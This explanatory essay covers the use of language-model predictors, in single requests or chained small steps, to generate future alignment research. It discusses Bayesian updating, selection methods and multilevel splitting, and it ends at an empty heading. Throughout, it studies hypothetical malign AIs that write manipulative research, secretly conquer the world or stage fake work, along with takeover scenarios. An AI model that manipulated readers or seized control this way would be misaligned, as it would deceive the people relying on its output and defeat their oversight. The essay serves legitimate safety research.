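# Reaching surprising content by feeding a predictor's outputs back in small steps

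## Language models as predictors, and why one leap to distant content fails

A language model is a program that takes text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, adjusting the network until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well. The result of this stage is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues patterns rather than answering questions, so it may follow a question with more questions.

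Given the title of a research paper dated ten years from now, a language model will generate text to follow it. In 2022 and 2023, a small group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, asked whether that text could be real research that nobody has done yet. One can ask the model for the paper in a single leap, or approach it through a chain of predictions, adding each output to the input for the next. Most of the argument for the chain comes from the problems with the single leap.

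### What a predictor predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the idea. It treats a language model as a predictive model, or predictor, which is a system that uses an internal model of the world to output what it expects to observe next. An earlier report by Paul Christiano and others had imagined a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief is going to take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct forecast shows a diamond even though the diamond is gone. On this view, a language model's camera is the whole procedure that turns events into training data: people write things down, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes and filters it. The model can't be used to obtain anything that never passes through that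 procedure.

Conditioning means giving the predictor an observation, usually as a prompt, and asking what would follow if the observation were real. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) describes a prompt that says an asteroid is about to strike the Earth and then introduces the last public broadcast before the impact. To predict the broadcast correctly, a strong predictor would have to account for how society had changed by then and when communications would fail. The output is text that is likely under that condition, but not necessarily good. In Jose's example, when the predictor is asked for a lot of paperclips, it predicts a world in which a person goes to a store to buy them.

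Conditioning on a future event also changes what a predictor infers about the past. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. These inferences depend on the predictor's training data, and the person who writes the prompt has little control over them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning on the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might attribute the move to a wish to be near family, but a model with more information, including the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, would need another cause, perhaps an earthquake.

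One can condition a predictor on a camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault. Putting the words "New York Times" above an article doesn't mean it came from the New York Times. Even a web address attached to the text is another observation that somebody could have faked. A prompt that announces a correct solution to a hard problem therefore conditions only on the announcement. The predictor fills in whatever hidden state of the world best explains that announcement, and a correct solution is only one possible explanation.

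### Bayes' rule in odds form

How the candidates compete is a matter of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. With two rival explanations it is easiest to work in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ probability of the evidence under explanation B)

Suppose a teacher estimates that for every 100 students who sit an exam honestly, one has the answer key. The odds of cheating are then 1 to 100. A student hands in a perfect paper, which students with the key almost always do and honest students do once in 1,000 attempts. The perfect paper is 1,000 times as probable under cheating, so the odds become 1,000 to 100, or 10 to 1. If the student had instead earned a decent mark, which an honest student reaches one time in five and a cheat can always get, the odds would be multiplied by only 5.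 They would then be 5 to 100, and the teacher would not need to investigate.

Cheating was equally rare in both cases. It was the better explanation of the perfect paper because honest work seldom produces one. The rule describes what a good predictor's outputs should look like, and no argument in this debate requires a neural network to carry out the sum literally.

### Why anyone wanted research from a predictor

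The programme developed in a series of online posts. Jose credits the basic strategy to a writer who publishes as Janus. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, sketched the boldest version in response to a question from Hubinger. The prompt describes a world that banned research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, controlled all but the simplest chips, and spent 2% of its income on the alignment problem for the next 2,000 years. In the year 4000 its researchers publish a textbook containing the solution, which independent readers and machine proof checkers confirm over the following century. The prompt ends where the textbook begins. Jermyn called this a way to get a "Textbook from the Future" without the wait.

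Jose's post followed in July 2022, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) appeared in September. Early in 2023, Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton put the argument together in their long paper.

They had two motives. First, they feared that dangerous AI would arrive before anyone knew how to align it, and predicted research might supply years of thinking that there would otherwise be no time to do. Second, a predictor seemed comparatively safe to build. Accuracy is a simple goal, so training seemed more likely to achieve it and less likely to produce a system with plans of its own. The predictor would then do the work of human researchers, which people have some experience in judging.

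### What a request for 2050 returns

Hubinger and colleagues tried asking GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for a solution directly. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote an essay that began with the statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, since an essay with that title would probably contain such a statement. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the output was presented as a full solution and at least seemed to attempt one. Nobody could tell from the text whether it was the best the model could do. They removed another example, which used a future date instead of the ARC label, after more testing left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

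Predictors have trouble with future dates. To predict what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, in 2050, a predictor would have to infer a plausible course of history up to that year. But all of its training data comes from before some cut-off, so any page in that data with a future date was written by a present-day author posing as a future one. The natural prediction for a page dated 2050 is therefore more writing of that kind. GPT-3.5 did tend to write from the standpoint of its own time, using "today" to mean the present even when instructed to write from the future.

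Hubinger and colleagues also had a related model judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. This is weak evidence, because the same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100, and the model accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The models are also several generations old, but the worry about training data does not depend on them.

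A related problem is that the model may predict fiction or a joke. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of an April Fools' post. Adding more observations to the prompt can help, such as that the textbook is still online a week later, that it did not first appear on April 1, and that specialists have published detailed reviews. But a long list of remarkable observations could also be explained by someone having made them up as a prompt, in which case the likeliest continuation is more prompt. Developers could also attach true dates and web addresses to all training text, or train in chronological order so that the model is always predicting forward. However, most of the jumps in chronological training are very short, and skill at those may not carry over to jumps of decades.

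Even if all of this works and the predictor can forecast 2050, distance is still a problem. The reason to ask for future research is to see what nobody has worked out yet, and that means going well beyond the writing the model learned from. If the model generalizes too little, it returns present ideas under a later date. If it generalizes very well, and the world is heading for a takeover by AI before 2050, the accurate forecast is whatever the AI in charge would publish under a researcher's name. Useful requests lie somewhere between these extremes, in a range of unknown width. That range is narrowest when catastrophe is most likely, which is also when people most need the research. If a predictor gave humanity a 1 in 32 chance of coming through safely and sampled its forecasts accordingly, 31 in 32 of them would come from worlds where humanity had not.

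Describing a safer world in the prompt, say one in which a researcher has worked undisturbed for 30 years, doesn't get a model to predict what that researcher would actually write. Defenders of this approach point out that the training data is full of fiction set in worlds unlike our own. But authors in our world wrote all of it, so it shows only what a present-day author imagines a person in a safer world would write. Specifying a future date works a little better, because forum posts span a range of years and a model could learn how they change and extend the trend. The training data has no similar range of worlds with and without dangerous AI.

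That answer is convincing about imitation of style, but it seems too strong for a predictor that has learned how causes work, which might derive an unfamiliar world much as it would derive the asteroid broadcast. An improbable world is also different from a remote one. Any exact sequence of rainy and sunny days over a whole summer is extremely improbable, but a predictor can handle it because each day is ordinary and no rival explanation accounts for the sequence better.

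### When a malign AI explains the text best

When a prompt contains brilliant research, a malign AI may well be a likelier source than human researchers. A malign AI here is a hypothetical system that writes text to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, almost certainly played by great human players, with one in 2022, almost certainly played by a machine. Similarly, a predictor might be conditioned on a full solution to the alignment problem a year from today. It is very improbable that human researchers would solve the problem so fast. It is also improbable that the predicted world contains a malign AI, but a capable enough one could produce the announcement at any time. The more impressive the result in the prompt, the more likely a malign AI becomes as its source, relative to humans. The simulation risk is the chance that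 the "solution" the predictor outputs is its guess at what a malign AI would write.

Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate the problem with a cartoonish scenario in which an AI that has secretly conquered its world spends a thousand years having humans do fake alignment research, expecting people elsewhere to simulate this world and copy the results. The problem matters even if the predictor isn't superhuman, because a human researcher earnestly imitating a hostile superintelligence would also be a poor source of advice. Asking for the solution as if it existed today is no safer, because a solution existing today is even less probable.

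How much of this to believe is disputed. In the comments under Jermyn's first post, one reader wanted to simulate only worlds that are reasonably probable given the present, because an unlikely future's probability tends to come from pasts in which something had already gone wrong. Jermyn reasonably asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than humans happening to do something strange. The answer depends on two unknown probabilities, the one the predictor initially assigns to a hidden malign AI and the chance that such an AI could meet whatever condition the prompt sets. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI would almost always succeed. Jermyn, rereading their post, remarked on how much their argument depends on that assumption. If the AI were less capable, the prompt's condition would raise the odds of a hidden malign AI by less.

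### Reception, and the fit with today's assistants

The programme did not catch on. In *The Case for Predictive Models*, Hudson (2024) recalls that reactions were mostly positive but there was very little discussion, and that most of the co-authors moved on to other things. Hudson suspects that the length of the 2023 paper put people off. A critic in the comments gave more substantive reasons, arguing that it is hard to know which condition a prompt really imposes, and that anyone who just tries prompts until the outputs look good has given up the understanding that was supposed to make the method safe. Hudson largely agreed about the models of the day but replied that the point was to prepare for stronger ones.

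In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judges that training on pure prediction has kept producing predictors without goals of their own through a great deal of scaling, which supports one part of the theory. Hubinger now worries about what developers do after that training.

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it on sample answers, then on human preferences between answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Some of this training is consistent with viewing the model as a predictor. Developers commonly penalize the model for straying far from the base model, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training under that constraint as moving probability around within what the base model had already learned. On that view, an assistant is a predictor whose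 outputs are always conditioned in the same way.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the strict form of the view is somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by Anthropic, that it will get a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%, as it should for a coin toss. The assistant's preferences had affected its prediction of the coin toss, which is a reason for care when using experiments on assistants as evidence about predictors.

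### From one leap to small steps

Most of the problems with the leap grow with its length, so an obvious response is to cover the distance in smaller steps. The user asks for research from the very near future, reads it, adds it to the prompt and asks for the next stretch. Each request stays closer to the model's training data and leaves less time for a malign AI to arise in the predicted world. Lucassen and Hubinger briefly mention running several simulations in a row and giving each one the results of the last. Hubinger and colleagues warn against doing this naively, because a year of research that appears overnight is less likely to be observed than a year of research that took a year.

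## How a chain of predictions is built

A chain needs a predictor and a prompt that grows. It runs as a loop:

1. State the context by filling the prompt with real documents, each with its date, up to the present.
2. Ask for the next period. Add the heading of a document that would exist at the end of that period, and let the model write the rest.
3. Check the output, or draw several candidates and keep the preferred one (selection).
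4. Add the output to the prompt, with a date.
5. Return to step 2 and ask for the period after that.

Ordinary text generation is already a chain of very small predictions. A language model outputs one token, adds it to its input and predicts the next. The loop above does the same with whole documents and whole years, and it pauses between rounds, when a person can step in.

People have also run the loop by hand. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write as realistic a history of the coming years as possible by writing a history of 2022, conditioning on it to write a history of 2023, and so on. Kokotajlo posted the years up to 2026 first so that readers' comments could inform the later ones. For *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, the writers started with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached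 an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They wrote a second branch after finishing the first ending.

A writer who runs into a problem in the part about 2027 can start over and change the part about 2025. The plain loop only moves forward, so a bad early output stays in the prompt unless someone removes it.

### Three rounds of an example

Suppose that in December 2026 a team wants to see where research on detecting when language models lie is heading. For the first round, the team puts fifty real papers in the prompt with their true dates. The prompt ends with the heading "Detecting deception in language models: a review of the year" and the date December 2027. The model then writes the review, which might report that a detector based on a network's internal activity did well on small models and failed on large ones.

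In the second round, the prompt contains the fifty papers, the full 2027 review, and the same heading with the date December 2028. The model now has to predict what researchers would do after a year in which the detector failed. It might write that two groups traced the failure to the examples used to build the detector, then fixed the detector.

The third prompt contains the papers, both reviews and a heading for December 2029. The model now continues a text in which a working detector exists, though it had no particular reason to predict one in the first round. Nobody ran the experiments in these reviews, so each result is the model's guess at what an experiment would have found, and later guesses depend on earlier ones.

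In this example, the team writes only headings about the future. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a more laborious prompt, meant to reach the desired content in one step. To get text from a world that has agreed to work together on alignment, the user would fabricate press statements, news articles and research publications about the agreement, then end the prompt with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". In a chain, the predictor generates most of the documents that lead up to the one the user wants.

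### Choices in the design

The biggest choice is what date to put on an output when it goes back into the prompt. The example is a forward-dated chain, which keeps the future dates, so simulated time advances each round and the model is predicting 2029 by the third. The team could instead import each output. It would change the date on the 2027 review to December 2026, present the review as something that already exists, and ask for 2027 again. The table shows what the third prompt would contain in each case, and what it would contain if the chain kept only its most recent output.

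| Design | Contents of the third prompt | Date of the review to be written |
|---|---|---|
| Future dates, full history | Fifty real papers, the predicted reviews of 2027 and 2028 | December 2029 |
| Future dates, last output only | The predicted review of 2028 | December 2029 |
| Imported outputs, full history | Fifty real papers and two predicted reviews, all with dates no later than December 2026 | December 2027 |

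With importing, the model never has to predict more than a year ahead, however many rounds the team runs, so a malign AI never has more than a year to arise in the predicted world. The drawback, which Hubinger and colleagues warn about, is that the research appears overnight. A forward-dated chain gives the research a normal history, but each round moves further into a future that may contain a malign AI.

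How much history to keep is partly a practical matter, because a model can take in only so much text at once and a long chain will eventually exceed the limit. The team could then drop the oldest documents, replace them with a summary, or keep only the last output. Hubinger and colleagues also mention training the model further on material that is too long for a prompt. They think this is mostly harmless when the material resembles the original training data. They are much more wary of training a model on its own outputs, as a chain would require, because it makes the model more likely to predict text by AIs. What a chain can reach depends heavily on how much history the team keeps and on selection.

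Chains also differ in whether a person reads each output before it goes back in. If nobody does, the chain is a long sample from the predictor, and a program can run it overnight. A reader can throw out a review that contradicts the previous year's, or correct a mistake before later rounds build on it. But if the reader rewrites an output, the model then continues a document that is partly its own prediction and partly the editor's opinion of what ought to happen.

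### Jermyn's proposals

In July 2022 Jermyn published a follow-up to *Conditioning Generative Models* that dropped one of its main assumptions. The textbook from the year 4000 depended on a model that could work out a different history from 2000 onwards. The follow-up assumes that the model can't generalize that far. For example, if a user described a past in which the industrial revolution never happened, the model might keep predicting industrialization because airplanes are so common in its training data. The follow-up therefore allows conditions only on events after the training data ends.

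The simplest proposal under this rule is to ask for the contents of the Alignment Forum five years from now. The prompt needs no special condition, and if the prediction works, the user gains a five-year lead. There is a small chance that a misaligned AI produced some of the predicted research, and a user who finds that chance too high can ask for an earlier date.

A user can also direct the research by adding the condition that researchers spend more time on the parts of the problem that seem most important. This is a mild change to the world, and Jermyn thinks it is unlikely to make a malign AI the better explanation. Jermyn thinks it is even better to ask the simulated researchers what they wish they had done. The suggested prompt introduces a research note by Paul Christiano from 2027, then five years away, titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". Readers might disagree with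 the note, but it could show them the pitfalls of a research agenda without anyone spending five years on it.

Jermyn would run these requests side by side and use the answers to decide what to ask next. This is also a loop, but an unusual one, because the user carries forward an idea of what to ask, and the predicted research itself can stay out of the prompt. Each run starts from the present and goes no more than five years out. Part of the problem remains, as *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out in discussing hindsight. A prompt in which researchers pick the right agenda at the start may still describe an unlikely event, because without hindsight they might well not have picked it.

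This approach works better for problems that people can divide up and work on separately than for problems where each result depends on the one before. Jermyn says alignment may be the second kind. Asking for a longer period of research makes it more likely that a malign AI wrote the answer. Jermyn considers importing five years of research, asking for another five, and repeating, but rejects the idea because the sudden appearance of future research almost guarantees that a powerful AI is involved.

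The remaining option is to make the safe period longer. One suggestion is to condition on the United States banning the export of designs for machine learning chips. Manufacturers abroad make most of these chips, so the ban would set production back a few years while new factories were built in the US. Jermyn considers the ban a fairly ordinary event to condition a model on, given the country's history of protectionism.

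The most ambitious suggestion is to steer the predicted civilization away from wanting advanced AI, and then collect thousands of years of its research. Jermyn's example is a new religion whose followers see dignity only in the fruits of human work and put their efforts into something like exploring space. If the prompt started with a series of strange and closely related changes in human values, the most likely explanation would be that an AI was manipulating everyone. So the user first makes advanced AI very unlikely for some years, with something like the chip ban, and only then introduces the social changes. Jermyn would begin with very mild conditions and explore them gradually, perhaps one month at a time, looking for a path that is both likely and entirely human.

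This month-by-month search is the closest of the post's proposals to a forward-dated chain with selection, but it is also the least worked out. Jermyn doesn't say how the user would recognize a likely path, or how many months the search would take. A commenter doubted that it could ever be competitive, since dangerous AI would probably arrive before any model could simulate a thousand years of history. Jermyn wasn't sure, but replied that longer simulations are to some extent just a matter of more computing power, since simulating twice as much history should take at most twice as much, and less if the model learns to take shortcuts. That may be right about computing power, but the thousandth year might still be less accurate than the first.

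### Sequential and recursive use

Jermyn's rules permit sequential use, in which a user asks the model a question, reads the answer, and uses it to write the next question. The loop at the start of this section is an example. The rules forbid recursive use, in which people inside the predicted world consult the same model. To predict what those people write, the model would have to predict its own answers to them, and those answers might depend on further simulated people consulting it. Jermyn fears that the model would settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy.

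Recursion is hard to avoid, even for a user who never asks for it. Real researchers are planning to query such a model, so an accurate prediction of the next five years will probably include researchers querying one. Adding the condition that nobody ever queries one makes the problem worse, because people seldom ignore a useful tool, and one explanation for why they would is that a malign AI is already in control.

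Jermyn offers two ways around this but is not fully satisfied with either. A developer could end the training data so early that nobody would plausibly build the model during the simulated period, which limits the user to questions about the recent past. Or the prompt could include an early event that stops people from using the model, such as a worldwide shortage of the necessary chips or a ban on generative models. Such an event also makes other advanced AI less likely, so it does less damage than simply stating that nobody uses the model.

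The difference between the two kinds of use is clear when the user only takes ideas from an answer, but less clear when the answer itself goes into the next prompt. A commenter asked whether importing research might bring the recursion problem back, and whether ordinary token-by-token generation has the same problem. Jermyn was "pretty concerned" about the first possibility. In a chain, the prompt contains text the model wrote, and if the model can detect this, its best prediction may be whatever it would write next, so it would be predicting itself even though the user has done nothing recursive.

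### What small steps are meant to gain

One reason to expect small steps to work is that short predictions are easier to learn. Chronological training gives a model little practice at predicting far ahead, but Hubinger and colleagues think that a model that robustly predicts a minute ahead could probably be iterated to predict much further. They don't test this. Reaching a year ahead in one-minute steps would take 525,600 predictions, so the model would have to be very robust.

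They describe the step-by-step reasoning of present-day models in similar terms. Writing out the steps divides one hard prediction into several easier ones and gives the model more computation. The user still has to ask who the model is predicting, and has to be able to trust that imagined reasoner at every step. In a chain, this means trusting the imagined author of every document.

Small steps are also supposed to keep each request plausible. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* has a simple calculation that shows when dividing up a request helps. Let *n* be the probability, according to the predictor, that the world contains no hidden malign AI, and let *x* be the chance that the prompt's condition comes true without one. Assume, as before, that a malign AI would always meet the condition. Then

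probability that the answer comes from humans = *nx* ÷ (*nx* + 1 − *n*)

Suppose *n* is 0.9 and a project has two hard parts, each of which humans would complete one time in ten. A single request for the finished project has an *x* of 0.01, and the answer comes from humans about 8% of the time. With a separate request for each part, each answer has a 47% chance of being human, and both are human about 22% of the time, so dividing the project nearly triples the chance of a safe result. If humans would instead complete the first part nine times in ten, the single request is slightly safer, at 45% against 42%, because each additional request adds another chance of getting an answer from a malign AI.

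The calculation treats the two requests as independent, so neither prompt contains the other's answer. That is fine for parts that two teams could work on at the same time. But people mainly want a chain for serial thinking, where the second part can't start until the first is finished. Hubinger and colleagues warn that short simulations greatly restrict how much serial thinking a user can extract, and running more of them in parallel doesn't make up for it. A chain makes up for it by putting the first answer in the second prompt. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists how to do this without too much risk as an open question.

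## What small steps can reach: sampling, selection and memory

How the team picks each output and how much of the earlier text stays in the prompt determine whether a chain can reach content that a single request can't. In the simplest case, the team uses every output the predictor samples and keeps all the text in the prompt.

### Pure sampling

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one given everything before it:

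P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂)

For the team that wants yearly reviews of lie-detection research, suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance to a 2027 review in which the detector fails on large models. If that happens, it gives a 50% chance to a fix in 2028, and if the fix happens, a 40% chance to wide use in 2029. No single step is surprising, but the whole path has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. A path of ten steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of one in ten billion.

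The team would get this path equally often by asking for all three reviews in one long document, because a language model generates the document token by token and the probabilities multiply in the same way. If the team asked directly for only the 2029 review, an exact predictor would give wide use a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. So for an exact predictor, sampling in small steps produces the same content as asking directly, and at the same rate, even if that rate is one in a million.

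A real model may do better working in small steps, because each step is easier to predict than the whole result at once. This can bring the model's output closer to what an exact predictor would produce, but it doesn't extend the range of what that predictor would produce.

### Why beliefs do not move on average

By the end of a ten-year chain, the prompt contains ten years of results, and it is tempting to think that the predictor has learned something from them. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that a detection method really works on large models. If the method works, a yearly review reports success 90% of the time. If it doesn't, a review still reports success 40% of the time, because some of the studies are poor. The probability that the next review reports success is then

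0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

The team samples a review and adds it to the prompt. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that the method works from 20% to 36% (0.18 ÷ 0.5), and a failure lowers it to 4% (0.02 ÷ 0.5). Each happens half the time, so the average probability remains 20%.

The general proof takes one line. For any review *d*, the probability of *d* times the probability of the hypothesis given *d* is the probability that both are true. Adding this up over all possible reviews gives back the original probability of the hypothesis:

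sum over *d* of P(*d*) × P(hypothesis given *d*) = sum over *d* of P(hypothesis and *d*) = P(hypothesis)

A sequence has the martingale property if its expected next value always equals its current value. The property holds when the predictor draws each review from its own forecast and then treats it as the document it forecast, one from 2027 or 2028. A forward-dated chain meets this condition, but an imported output doesn't, because the predictor forecast the text for one date and then sees it under another.

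Individual chains do move a long way. Ten successes in a row raise the probability that the method works from 20% to 99.9%. If a chain runs for long enough, this probability almost always ends up close to 0% or 100%. It ends up near 100% in about 20% of chains and near 0% in about 80%, although nobody has run an experiment in any of them. The final probability in a single chain is therefore no evidence about whether the method works. Running a thousand chains and counting how they end would only recover the 20% that the predictor started with.

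The same property limits how often a chain can reach a surprising conclusion. Suppose the predictor gives some claim a probability of one in 1,000, and the team stops each chain as soon as that probability reaches 50%. The average probability across all chains, including the stopped ones, must still be one in 1,000, so at most one chain in 500 can reach 50%, no matter how many steps it takes or how small they are.

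### Tests on language models

Language models are not exact Bayesian predictors, and several groups have measured how far they fall short. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin or the patients in a drug trial. For the coin, the forecast for the next flip should match the forecast for the hundredth, and letting the model generate the flips in between shouldn't change the forecast on average. If it does, the model is treating its own guesses as new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes call these errors "introspective hallucinations".

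Falck and colleagues showed each model 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, had the model continue the sequence, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures became more frequent over 100 more flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on simulated patient records written in words. The largest GPT-3 model did better on the coins than its two successors, and the researchers suggest that the reason may be the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

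They also give a simple reason to expect departures from Bayesian behaviour on long paths. If a model departs with probability *p* at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *m* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) were more positive in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models often start with a biased prior about the coin but then update on the flips they see broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The martingale property holds for any prior, so a chain that starts from a bad one could be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong at every step.

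Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions, where the exact probability of each option can be read from the network. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a set of commonsense questions, these runs were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Accuracy returned to 78% when the sequence started with five answers that the model had given independently. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the shift. Kim and colleagues stress that stable averages are necessary for Bayesian behaviour but don't guarantee it. *Position* (2025), which argues for networks trained specifically to make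 Bayesian predictions, describes a milder version of the pattern in such networks, where average uncertainty shrinks slightly over the first few steps and then holds steady.

A model reasoning step by step about a question with no known answer is closer to a chain of research reviews than coin flips or repeated answers are. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reasoning in six models. The questions covered forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it favoured an answer at each point. The researchers then fitted a line to predict each change in belief from the belief before it. For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope should be zero.

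The slope of belief change against initial belief was positive in 51 of the 54 setups that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they already favoured. On forecasting questions the average slope was 0.037 per step, so when the initial belief was ten percentage points higher, the change was about 0.4 points more favourable. That is small for one step, but it can add up over many. The forecasting setups with slopes further from zero were also less accurate. Random errors in reading the initial belief can't explain the result, because they would push the slope below zero. If the same tendency appears in chains of documents, a chain will settle on its early guesses faster than it would with an exact predictor.

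### Selection

The limits on pure sampling no longer apply once the team selects. In best-of-*n* selection, the team keeps the highest-scoring of *n* candidates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far this moves the output from the model's default. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times as probable selection has made each one, and its unit is the nat. At one nat, a typical selected output is about 2.7 times as probable as it was by default.

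To find the shift, rank everything the model might write by its score, and let *u* be the fraction of outputs that a given output beats. Without selection, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, one candidate has to land at *u* and the other *n* − 1 below it, so values near *u* become *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of that factor is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, and for the best of *n* the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*. This gives

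shift = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

With eight candidates, the shift is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each possible output is very improbable, as any particular page of text is, but it can be far too high when there are only a few possible outputs. If a model can only write "yes" or "no" and each is equally likely, selection can never shift it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

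They also proved that when someone selects at every step of a longer output, the bounds add up. Keeping the best of eight candidates at each of ten yearly reviews can therefore move a chain about 12 nats, and requires 80 candidate reviews. If the team instead wrote complete ten-year chains and kept the best one, moving 12 nats would require ln *n* to be about 13, which means about 460,000 chains of ten reviews each. The table gives the same comparison for other values of *n*.

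| Candidates per step | Candidate reviews over ten steps | Largest shift over ten steps | Complete chains needed for the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.9 nats | about 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.4 nats | about 1,600 |
| 8 | 80 | 12 nats | about 460,000 |
| 16 | 160 | 18 nats | about 250 million |

Selecting at each step takes less work because the team never finishes the chains that start badly. Keeping one of eight candidates at each of ten steps amounts to choosing among 8¹⁰ (about a billion) possible chains, but the team writes out only one in full.

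All of this assumes that someone can score a partial chain. A useful score for the 2027 review would estimate how good the 2036 review will be if the chain continues from there. Beirami and colleagues note that their bound holds wherever the scores come from, so it measures how far a chain moves, not whether the direction is useful. A reader who always picks the review with the most progress will favour whichever approach looks best that year, and may discard a slow one that would have worked eventually. Selecting among finished chains avoids this problem because the reader only has to judge the final result. For some results, such as a mathematical proof, that is much easier than judging a promising start.

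The practical savings are also smaller than the table suggests. Beirami and colleagues report that, in practice, stepwise selection on stretches of a single response has generally matched ordinary best-of-*n* with about a tenth as many candidates. By contrast, the worked example goes from 460,000 candidates to 8, a reduction by a factor of more than 50,000.

In the earlier example of the detection method, a ten-year chain produced by pure sampling reports success every year about 7% of the time. But if the team draws eight reviews each year and keeps one that reports success, more than 99% of chains report ten successes, because at least one of the eight almost always does. If the predictor treats these reviews as if they had not been selected, its probability that the method works rises from 20% to 99.9%. The martingale property no longer applies, because the reviews in the prompt are not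 fair samples from the predictor's forecast.

Judged by the outcomes in the reviews, though, the chain has gone from a 7% event to a near certainty, a shift of about 2.7 nats rather than 12. The candidates differed mostly in wording, and the team was selecting on a single yes-or-no fact. It could also have sampled complete chains and found one with ten successes after about 14 attempts. Stepwise selection gives an enormous advantage only when the target is very rare and every step offers many meaningfully different options.

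### Reaching a rare event in stages

Scientists have used multilevel splitting, a more careful version of stepwise selection, since the 1950s to study events that are too rare to simulate directly. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces it to Kahn and Harris's work on how particles pass through matter and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth's work on the shapes of long molecules.

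Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million. The user picks six levels on the way to it, with the event itself as the last, such that a simulation at one level reaches the next one time in ten. The procedure might then go like this:

1. Start 1,000 simulations and keep the 100 or so that reach the first level.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Continue each copy with fresh randomness, and keep the ones that reach the next level.
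4. Repeat until the simulations reach the last level.

After about 6,000 partial runs, roughly 100 simulations have reached the event. If every run started from the beginning, it would take about 100 million runs to see the event that often. The method uses the chain rule. As *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains, it writes the small probability as a product of conditional probabilities, each much larger and therefore much easier to simulate.

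Unlike best-of-*n*, splitting gives an estimate of the event's probability, which is the product of the fractions of simulations that survived each level. A team could apply this to a chain of reviews, where the first level might be a review that explains why the detector fails, the next one that reports a fix, and the last one in which other groups confirm the fix. If the team reached the last level, it would have the predicted research and an estimate of that outcome's probability under the predictor. If it had instead taken the best of eight at every step, it would have little idea whether the outcome was a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million event.

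Splitting reduces the computation needed to find a rare event, but doesn't make the event any more likely. It also needs levels that lie on the way to the target, and choosing them is the scoring problem again. For a particle passing through a wall, depth is an obvious measure of progress. Research has no measure nearly as good, because a field can be one idea away from a solution without anyone being able to tell.

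### Keeping only the last output

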